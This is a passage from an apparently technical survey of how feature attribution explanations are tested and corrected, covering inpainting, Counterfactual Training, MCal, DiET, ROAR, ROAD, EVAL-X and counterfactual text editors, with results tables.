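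Agarwal and Nguyen show this with a photograph of a freight car. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowers the classifier's probability from 0.83 to 0.39. When an inpainter fills the same area, it completes the car. If the probability then hardly changes, the classifier may have ignored that part of the car, or the inpainter may have put it back, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A better inpainter would complete the car more convincingly and lower the attribution further, even though the classifier is the same.

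Removing larger regions helps, because an inpainter is less likely to paint the car back in when no part of it is visible. Shapley values are also less affected than methods that remove one feature at a time, since many of the subsets they use keep too little of the input to reveal the missing feature. But an inpainter can still restore a removed object from its context. If a photograph shows a lead and a collar, a good inpainter may well paint a dog's head in the hole between them.

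## Training or correcting the model for replaced inputs

An inpainter can restore the feature it was supposed to remove. A grey square or a mask token avoids this problem and takes almost no computation to insert, but the model has rarely or never seen inputs that contain one. Several groups therefore keep the placeholder and either train the model on inputs with missing features or correct its outputs afterwards.

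### Counterfactual Training

Hase and colleagues propose training text classifiers on both complete and shortened passages. Each passage in a training batch appears twice with the same label, once complete and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Choosing the words with a real explanation method would match later use more closely, but such methods can run the model hundreds or thousands of times per passage, which is far too slow during training.

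They call this Counterfactual Training. It is meant to reduce social misalignment, where scores reflect the random seed instead of what the model learned from data. In the earlier single-word sentiment example, two models gave a lone mask token 0.50 and 0.90. Suppose the training data also contain a masked copy of each word, and 60% of the words are positive. Both models then learn to output about 0.60 for the mask, so "superb" scores about 0.35 and "decent" about 0.20 with either seed.

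The same reasoning applies to longer texts. The training loss is cross-entropy, and for copies that keep only the words in $S$, the output with the lowest expected loss is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of the label given those words. A perfect model's conditional value function equals this probability, so Counterfactual Training moves explanations towards being "true to the data" without a second model to generate replacement words. Hase and colleagues don't claim that this training fully removes the influence of the seed.

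### Five ways to remove a word

To find out which placeholders disturb a model least, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, with ten random seeds each on two datasets. SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, using five methods:

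- **Attention mask:** the model ignores the removed words, but the others keep their positions.
- **Mask token:** the special symbol takes each word's place.
- **Deletion:** the remaining words close up into a shorter text.
- **Zero vector:** zeros replace the word's internal vector.
- **Marginalisation:** a language model fills the gaps with plausible words, and the program averages the classifier's predictions over ten such fillings.

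The attention mask and the mask token preserved accuracy best. The better of the two had a maximum lead over the third-best method of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with the zero vector than with the mask token.

Marginalisation was often more than ten points worse than the best method, although it is the only one that produces anything like ordinary sentences. A likely reason is that plausible words carry information. If a program hides "dull" in "a dull film", a language model may well fill in "great", whereas a mask token gives no information about the film. The comparison was also uneven, because marginalisation was so slow that Hase and colleagues used only one removal from each text. For the faster methods, they took the majority answer over ten random removals, which together reveal more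 of the text than one does.

They then applied Counterfactual Training to BERT on SNLI with each of the four methods that need little compute. Accuracy on inputs with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the methods performed almost equally well. With 80% of the words missing, the attention mask and the zero vector still differed by 2.2 points. The choice of placeholder therefore matters mainly for models without this training.

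Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The change ranged from a tiny gain on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to a loss of 1.5 points on Evidence Inference, which asks about the results of clinical trials. The margin of error for Evidence Inference is about three points, so that loss could be due to chance. The accuracy figures come from only the best of ten seeds for each dataset.

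### Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness

Two common scores for explanations use the same formula,

$$f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x')_{\hat y},$$

where $\hat y$ is the class the model predicts for the complete input $x$, and $x'$ is an altered input. For **Sufficiency**, $x'$ keeps only the features that the explanation ranks highest. A low score is good, because it means that those features alone preserve the model's confidence. For **Comprehensiveness**, $x'$ keeps everything except those features, and a high score is good. Hase and colleagues averaged each score over explanations that select 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

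Suppose a model is 98% confident that a review is positive. If its confidence drops to 90% when it sees only the two highest-ranked words, their Sufficiency is 8 points. If its confidence drops to 55% when it sees the review without those words, their Comprehensiveness is 43 points. Sufficiency can be negative, because a few words may make the model more confident than the whole text does.

After Counterfactual Training, both scores often got worse. The following results are for random search, which tries many random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score:

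| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.1 | −12.7 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| SST-2 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 56.1 | 49.0 |

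The Sufficiency result for SNLI is the most suspicious. A sentence pair has about 25 words, so an explanation that selects 5% of them keeps two. On average over the four levels, the ordinary models were more confident in the selected words than in the complete sentences, although the task is to compare the two sentences. After Counterfactual Training, they were 15 points less confident in the selected words, which seems much more sensible.

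Hase and colleagues conclude that it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they seem easier to explain, since the scores depend so heavily on how a model handles altered inputs. But a lower score doesn't prove that the new explanations are better, either. A model trained on inputs with missing words should lose less confidence when any words are removed, which lowers Comprehensiveness even if the explanation is as good as before. The scores didn't worsen for every method. For integrated gradients on SNLI, Sufficiency improved from 43.8 to 32.9 and Comprehensiveness from 34.0 to 43.2.

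It is safer to compare explanation methods on the same model. Hase and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients and several kinds of search, with a limit of about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Only their own method, Parallel Local Search, consistently beat random search. It starts ten searches from random selections of words. Each search repeatedly tries a new selection, usually by swapping a kept word for a hidden one, and accepts it only if the score improves. On BoolQ with Counterfactual Training, it reached a Comprehensiveness of 47.8, compared with 36.3 for LIME and 31.6 for random search. On film reviews short enough to check every possible selection, it found the best one or came within 0.01 points of it.

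LIME did worse than random search on Sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. This is a poor result for such a popular method, but the searches had an advantage because they optimised Sufficiency directly. LIME also gives every word a number, while a search only selects some of the words.

### A linear correction for a frozen model

Retraining is expensive for a large model and impossible for someone who can only send inputs to it. Sridhar and colleagues therefore leave the model alone and add a small linear layer to its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the vector $f(x')$ of raw class scores for an ablated input and replaces it with

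$$r = W f(x') + b,$$

where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector. The program fits both so that the corrected prediction for $x'$ matches the class $c$ that the model predicted for the complete input $x$. It minimises the average cross-entropy over pairs of complete and ablated inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}(W, b) = E\Big[\log \sum_k e^{r_k} - r_c\Big].$$

With four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only 20 numbers, and fitting them takes a few seconds.

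The loss is convex in $W$ and $b$, so every local minimum is global. Because the model is frozen, each $f(x')$ is a fixed vector, which makes $r$ a linear function of $W$ and $b$. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting the linear term $r_c$ and averaging. Training therefore can't get stuck at different losses from different starting points. Sridhar and colleagues add that it always reaches the same solution, which is slightly too strong, since adding the same number to every entry of $b$ gives a different solution with the same predictions.

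Convexity does not prevent overfitting either. With 1,000 classes, the model has about a million parameters to fit, and the training loss can approach zero without predictions on new examples improving. Sridhar and colleagues recommend regularisation or a diagonal $W$, which needs only one multiplier and one offset per class.

For example, a two-class model might give a half-black brain scan with a visible tumour a raw score of 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy", which corresponds to a 73% probability of "healthy". If black patches typically add 2 to the "healthy" score, the correction subtracts 2 from it, which raises the probability of "tumour" from 27% to 73%.

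### Results and fairness of the comparison

Sridhar and colleagues compared MCal with other repairs on eight medical datasets. The table gives the missingness bias for five of these datasets. This measure compares how often a model predicts each class on complete and on ablated inputs, and zero is best.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Different replacement | Retraining | Change of architecture or built-in support | MCal |
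|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| Breast cancer table | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Fetal heart table | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

The alternative replacements were the dataset's mean colour for images, deletion for text and the mean for tabular data. MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining had about a tenth of MCal's bias.

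A linear layer can beat retraining the whole model partly because the comparison favours MCal. The program fits a separate correction for each share of features removed, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, while the retrained model has to handle all these shares after training with half the features missing on average. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all shares typically does worse than retraining. With longer training on the tabular data, retraining sometimes beat MCal.

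They also compared MCal with temperature scaling, the method that Decker and colleagues adapt to correct a model's confidence. Temperature scaling left the bias at 0.102 on the breast cancer table and reduced it only from 0.170 to 0.165 on the chest X-rays. The bias measure counts predicted classes, which temperature scaling isn't designed to change, so the comparison isn't a fair test of that method.

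Accuracy is better evidence for MCal than low bias, because a model with low bias can still get individual predictions wrong. Sridhar and colleagues plot accuracy for three datasets and find that the correction improves it at every level of ablation. This suggests that the frozen model's outputs still contained information about the right class that the bias had hidden.

For some models, missingness bias is largely a shift in the outputs, which Sridhar and colleagues call "superficial". They acknowledge that it may be harder to correct in other models. If an unfamiliar input causes the model to lose information before it reaches the output, a linear layer cannot recover it.

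### Built-in support for missing values

A model that accepts missing values may still need correction, as the mixed results in the table show. For the language model, blocking attention to the removed words reduced the bias from 0.161 to 0.027. For XGBoost, leaving entries empty roughly doubled the bias on the breast cancer table and nearly tripled it on the fetal heart table, but reduced it from 0.117 to 0.081 on a third medical table, PhysioNet. Changing the vision transformer to drop patches reduced the bias a little on the chest X-rays and increased it slightly on the brain scans, although token dropping had worked well on ImageNet.

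XGBoost probably did badly because its training rows were complete, so it had no missing values to learn from. Randomly deleting values from those rows would supply some, which is essentially Counterfactual Training for tables. Training on data where values were already missing might not be enough, because the absence of a value can itself be informative. If a hospital orders a test only for patients who look seriously ill, a missing result is evidence of good health, and XGBoost may correctly learn to treat it that way. An explanation method that deletes a patient's test result would then give the model evidence that the patient is healthy.

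### Does the correction erase real effects?

MCal trains the corrected output for an ablated scan to match the prediction for the complete scan, even when the black patches cover the tumour. This could make the correction cancel the effect of losing the most important evidence. In the two-class example, however, if covering the tumour lowers its raw score from 1 to −1, the corrected scores are −1 and 0, and the probability of "tumour" still falls from 73% to 27%. The correction removes only the part of the shift that black patches usually cause.

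This works because the linear layer receives only the model's scores, not the original image, so it can't determine whether a particular scan showed a tumour before the patches covered it. At best, it can estimate how often scans with similar scores came from complete scans that the model classified as "tumour". If this happened in 30% of cases, the ideal corrected probability is 30%. That is a reasonable estimate of how the model would classify the complete scan, but it doesn't measure how much tumour is visible.

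Counterfactual Training has a similar safeguard, since a model can't reliably recover a label when all the evidence for it is gone. But both methods can reduce the measured effect of evidence that is also available elsewhere in the input. If "superb" and "delighted" both show that a review is positive, a model trained with missing words may learn to rely on either, so removing only one has little effect.

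A linear correction also changes explanations less than one might expect. Take a model that outputs a single score, the log odds $z$ of a tumour, so that the corrected score is $az + b$ with $a > 0$. Every Shapley value for the log odds is then multiplied by $a$, and the ranking of the features stays the same. Suppose instead that the offset varies with the number $k$ of patches kept, while $a$ stays at 1. With $d$ patches, each Shapley value changes by

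$$\frac{b_d - b_0}{d}.$$

If the uncorrected model's log odds fall by 4 only because all 16 patches turn black, each patch gets 0.25 too much credit. The correction subtracts 0.25 from every patch, so an empty patch near the border correctly gets zero, but the ranking again stays the same. The ranking can change if $a$ also varies with $k$, if the explanation uses probabilities, or if there are several classes, because the corrected score for one class then combines the scores for all of them.

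Sridhar and colleagues report better Sufficiency for LIME and SHAP on the brain scans after correction. However, MCal trains the model to give the same answer with and without the missing patches, which should improve Sufficiency for almost any ranking, even a random one. Sridhar and colleagues also treat a fall in Comprehensiveness, which they call "sensitivity", as a sign that the corrected model is more robust, whereas Hase and colleagues would treat it as a worse score for the explanation. Scoring the old and new rankings on the same model could show whether the rankings themselves had improved.

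### Models that tolerate erasure

Training with randomly removed features teaches a model to tolerate the loss of any feature, including those of the object it is supposed to recognise. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) propose training it to tolerate only the loss of irrelevant features, which they call distractors. A classifier of cows and camels should give the same answer when a uniform colour replaces the sky, but not necessarily when it replaces the camel.

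Nobody marks the distractors in advance, so their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), finds them while it adjusts the model. It starts with a copy $g$ of the original model $f$ and a mask $m$ for each image that keeps every pixel. Write $x_m$ for the image after a uniform colour has replaced everything outside the mask. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Shrink the mask while keeping the output stable, by minimising $\lVert m \rVert_1 + \lambda_1 \lVert g(x) - g(x_m) \rVert_1$, where $\lVert m \rVert_1$ measures the mask's size.
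2. Round the mask so that it either keeps or removes each pixel.
3. Adjust the model to minimise $\lVert g(x) - g(x_m) \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert_1$.

The last term keeps the new model's outputs on complete images close to the original's. The final masks are the explanations.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, adding a barely visible patch of noise to every normal image. When they moved the patch to the pneumonia images, the original classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it clearly relied on the patch. DiET's masks had an average overlap of 0.82 with the patch, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of four gradient-based methods reached 0.53. On images of a large digit among small digits and noise, DiET's overlap was only 0.46, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative.

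The new models agreed with the originals on at least 99.5% of complete images in the three datasets tested, and on at least 97.5% after everything outside the mask had been replaced. DiET requires the original model and its full training data, so an outside auditor usually couldn't use it.

### Does it still explain the original model?

Two models can give the same output for every real input but compute it differently, as in the example of two equal features. If the original model for such data is $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, DiET might choose a mask that keeps only $x_1$ and change the model to $g = x_1$. The explanation then marks $x_2$ as irrelevant, although the original model used both features equally.

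Bhalla and colleagues prove that their kind of mask finds all the informative features if the model is optimal and the data lack this sort of redundancy. The theorem also defines the correct features as those that predict the label, but a particular model may use different ones. The chest X-rays are a convincing test because the features that predict the label there are also the ones the model uses.

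Hase and colleagues raise a related objection to a method that judges explanations with a separate model trained on altered inputs. The separate model may not show whether an explanation is faithful to the model that performs the task. They avoid this problem by using the model trained with Counterfactual Training for the task itself. The problem returns, however, if a bank has already rejected an applicant with an ordinary model and then explains the decision of a retrained copy.

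This objection applies less to MCal because it leaves the original network unchanged, but the explanation still describes the network together with its correction. The engineer with the broken sensor would still need the uncorrected output. The corrected output may be more useful to a doctor who asks which parts of a scan support a diagnosis, if the correction barely changes predictions on complete scans.

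One way to test whether an explanation of the altered model also applies to the original is to replace the lowest-ranked features in the original model's inputs and see whether its performance falls. Bhalla and colleagues did this with DiET's attributions, which generally did better than gradient-based ones on the original model too. This is some evidence that the explanations apply to the original model, but that model was not trained on images with erased pixels, so the test reintroduces the unfamiliar inputs that the tuning was meant to address.

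## Testing explanations by deleting features

Bhalla and colleagues checked DiET by replacing the lowest-ranked features, which is one form of the most common test for explanations. A program sorts an input's features by attribution, replaces them a few at a time and records the model's output after each step. A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked features first, so the output should fall quickly if the explanation is good. An insertion test starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the highest-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly. The area under the curve summarizes either result as one number. Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency apply the same idea to text, measured at a few fixed levels.

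Both tests need replacement values, as do perturbation methods for producing explanations. Suppose the model is $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the input is $(1, 3)$, and the features have means of 0 and 2.5. Occlusion with zeros ranks $x_2$ first, because removing it lowers the output by 3, compared with 2 for $x_1$. This explanation passes a deletion test that also uses zeros, since the output falls from 5 to 2 at the first step. It fails if the test uses means, because removing $x_2$ lowers the output only to 4.5, while removing $x_1$ would have lowered it to 3.

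Using the same replacement value in the explanation and the deletion test can also hide a mistake. If black squares bias a brain-scan classifier towards "healthy", occlusion with black patches can rank an empty patch highly, and a deletion test with black patches will confirm the ranking. Testing with another colour might expose the mistake, but it might also create other unfamiliar inputs, and then a bad score could be due to either the explanation or the test.

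### Remove and retrain

Sara Hooker and her co-authors designed a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate lost information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random initial weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
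4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and train five networks each time.

Lower accuracy gives the explanation a better score. The replacement colour was present throughout the new networks' training, so it should no longer distort their predictions.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). With a second version of the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, this took 540 altered datasets and, at five networks each, 2,700 rounds of training. As controls, they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which highlights edges without consulting the model. Some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, were:

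| Ranking | Top 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Sobel filter | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 39.2 | 10.4 | 53.4 |

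The gradient method uses the model's slope for each pixel, and guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network. These two methods and integrated gradients did worse than choosing pixels at random, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when 10% of pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. They compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, then average the squared gradients or take their variance, respectively. Simply averaging the gradients didn't help. On Birdsnap, networks reached 65.0% accuracy after losing the 90% of pixels that averaged gradients ranked highest, compared with 66.7% on complete photographs and 38.1% after random removal.

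### What retraining changes

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They fitted a linear model and deleted features in the order of the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even though the first features deleted were uninformative, but with retraining it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

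The ROAR paper counts the quick fall as an error of the ordinary deletion test, which is not quite fair, because the fitted model did rely on the twelve uninformative features. All 16 features in the paper's formula share a noise term, and the best linear model gives weight to those twelve to subtract this noise from the other four. Replacing them therefore damaged the model's predictions. ROAR correctly found that the twelve features aren't needed to predict the label, but that finding describes the data rather than the fitted model.

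The same difference causes trouble when features are redundant. If two features are always equal and the model is $f = x_1$, a correct explanation ranks $x_1$ first. After $x_1$ is removed, the retrained model uses $x_2$, so accuracy stays the same and the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop when that happens. This helps if the explanation ranks the redundant features close together, but $f = x_1$ gives no reason to rank $x_2$ second.

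ROAR also cannot assess a single explanation. It trains new networks on images altered according to many thousands of explanations, then measures their accuracy over a whole test set. A doctor who doubts the explanation of one scan learns only how well the explanation method does on average, for networks other than the one that made the diagnosis.

### When the mask reveals the class

When the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest were removed from ImageNet images, new networks trained on the remaining tenth reached 68.2% accuracy. Networks trained on only the highest-ranked tenth reached 70.4%, and those trained on a random tenth reached less than 64%. It's odd that the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels are both more informative than a random selection.

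One possible explanation is that the networks also learn from where the missing pixels are. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on that retraining supplies this extra cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how it affects the score. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask that marks the removed pixels, $x'$ for the altered image and $I$ for mutual information. Then

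$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. On the right, the first term is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information about the class in the shape of the mask. The last term is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the altered image is known. If a fixed colour makes the removed pixels obvious, the last term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask.

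Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good explanation highlights the object, so the test covers it with grey. The remaining background contains no information about the answer, but a new network can learn the answer from the position of the grey area. Accuracy stays at 100%, so the good explanation fails the test.

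To measure how much masks reveal about a picture's class, they trained a network on masks without any pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With masks from one variant of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the complete pictures.

### ROAD

Their remedy is to make the removed pixels hard to find. Noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the edge-sharing neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets $4 \times 0.6/6 + 4 \times 0.3/12 = 0.5$. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves a system of linear equations for all of them together. It then adds a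 little noise, because a network could otherwise recognise the filled pixels as exact averages of their neighbours.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing either the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first, with and without retraining. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 none:

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
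|---|---|---|
| Most vs least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were replaced with a fixed colour, one variant of integrated gradients ranked best in its group under one order of removal and worst under the other. When the pixels were imputed instead, retraining the model changed the rankings so little that Rong and colleagues left it out, and they called the resulting method ROAD (remove and debias). Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with retraining.

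All eight methods were versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the high agreement may not extend to very different methods. Agreement between two tests also doesn't show that either is right, since they may share a bias. Replacing removed pixels with an average of their neighbours can introduce such a bias. When the removed pixels are isolated, the imputation restores most of them from their surroundings, much as an inpainter can restore a removed object.

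### Why smooth explanations score well

Song, Cha and Seo show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest version 2026) that the shape of the removed region strongly affects ROAR results. They removed pixels from bird photographs in two ways, neither of which depended on the model. With half of each photograph removed, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.2% if they formed a single random rectangle. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%.

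Hooker and colleagues used a random control that removed scattered pixels. Any method that removes pixels in clumps can easily beat this control. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels that were more spread out. Some of the large advantage of these two methods may therefore come from the shape of their masks, though nobody has measured how much.

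Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps similarly improved its ROAR result to match those of two methods with smoother maps.

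An attribution map may deserve its better score after blurring. If the map is noisy, averaging neighbouring values may make it clearer which region the model relied on, even though it can't add information. The comparison of scattered pixels with rectangles is clearer evidence of a bias, because neither mask contained any information about the model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

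### A separate evaluator

Some explanation methods train one network, the selector, to pick the important features of an input, and a second, the predictor, to classify the input from those features alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that the selector can classify a handwritten digit from the complete image and encode the answer in its choice of pixel. For instance, it can select one particular pixel for every image of a 3 and another for every image of a 4. L2X, a popular method of this kind, reached 96.0% accuracy on digits while selecting a single pixel. ROAR wouldn't detect this problem, because a network retrained on the selected pixels can learn the same code.

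EVAL-X prevents the evaluator from learning the code by training it without any explanations. During training, each feature of each input has a 50% chance of removal, regardless of its content. The evaluator $q$ learns to maximise

$$E\big[\log q(y \mid x_R)\big],$$

where $x_R$ is an input with a random set $R$ of features kept and a placeholder in the other positions. As with Counterfactual Training, the ideal output is the true probability of the label $y$ given the kept features. The program then shows the evaluator the features an explanation selected. For L2X, accuracy on the digits fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about what guessing would achieve. INVASE, a similar method, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid the problem, fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

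They also describe how joint training can lead a selector to omit a feature that affects the prediction. Suppose the result of a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. A selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others but never the blood test, because the predictor can infer the blood test result from that choice. In three artificial datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, while REAL-X selected it for all of them.

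EVAL-X also has to extrapolate. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, and with random removal about 99.7% of the training inputs keep between 350 and 434 pixels, while practically none keep only one. The conclusion about L2X is surely right, since nobody could tell ten digits apart from one pixel, but the scores of explanations that keep, say, 5% of an image are less certain. REAL-X also has an advantage in this test because it trains its own predictor with the same random removal.

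In a task to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X, which is close to chance because about half the images were in each class. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 X-rays gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X 3.57. They judged whether the selected regions would be enough for a diagnosis, which doesn't show what a classifier used. EVAL-X has the same limitation if it learns from the true labels. To test an explanation of a particular model, it would have to learn from that model's outputs.

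### Fluent counterfactual text

For language models, another option is to rewrite the important words instead of deleting them. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. They hide the 10% of words that an explanation ranks highest, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the explained model's second choice of label. If the explained model's answer doesn't change, they hide another 10%, up to half the text. The better the explanation, the fewer words the editor should have to replace to change the answer.

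Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested explanations of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, using one version fine-tuned for each task and another trained only to follow instructions in general. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original texts. For the instruction-following model, 81% of film reviews were out-of-distribution after KernelSHAP's highest-ranked words were deleted, and at least 98% were after those words were replaced with a mask or "unknown" token. With the three editors they tried, the share was between 2% and 6%.

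For the fine-tuned model, the rate was close to zero with every kind of replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to changes of style, so the fine-tuned model may be bad at detecting unusual text. The low rate therefore doesn't show that a review full of mask tokens is ordinary text.

The average share of words hidden, for 200 film reviews and the smallest editor, was:

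| Attribution method | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Removing one word at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

KernelSHAP and integrated gradients did no better than chance, or only slightly better. The settings may partly explain the result for integrated gradients, since the program averaged the gradient at only five points and the method's inventors recommend at least 20. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the instruction-following model.

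The test also measures something slightly different from what a deletion test measures. Deletion only removes evidence, whereas an editor that turns "a great film" into "a terrible film" adds evidence for the other label. A word can therefore score well because its position is a convenient place to insert a contradiction, even if the word itself had little influence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may also find shortcuts that happen to change the model's answer.

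*Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to images. A generative network turns a picture of one class into a matching picture of another, and the method keeps the pair only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 80%. It then copies the highlighted pixels from the real picture into the generated one and measures how far the classifier returns to its original answer. Orientation, lighting and background should mostly match, so the pasted regions fit better than grey squares would, though the resulting image still combines parts of two pictures.

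### Do rankings survive a change of replacement?

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared the rankings of attribution methods under seven kinds of replacement: the three editors, deletion, two placeholder tokens, and blocking the model's attention to the words. For the fine-tuned model, all seven gave similar rankings. For the instruction-following model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the rankings from the other replacements had little in common. The editors were trained on the same task in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated replacements would be.

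This suggests that a ranking is more likely to stay the same if the model handles the altered inputs well. But other factors must matter too, since Picard and colleagues showed that, for linear models, the best method can change with the replacement value even without any extrapolation error.

Sarpong and Commey note in their 2026 survey that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that addresses this problem by testing methods in many settings and combining the results. The combined ranking is less likely to depend on one lucky choice of replacement value. However, it still depends on the settings included, and if most of them use fixed colours, a bias common to fixed colours will remain.
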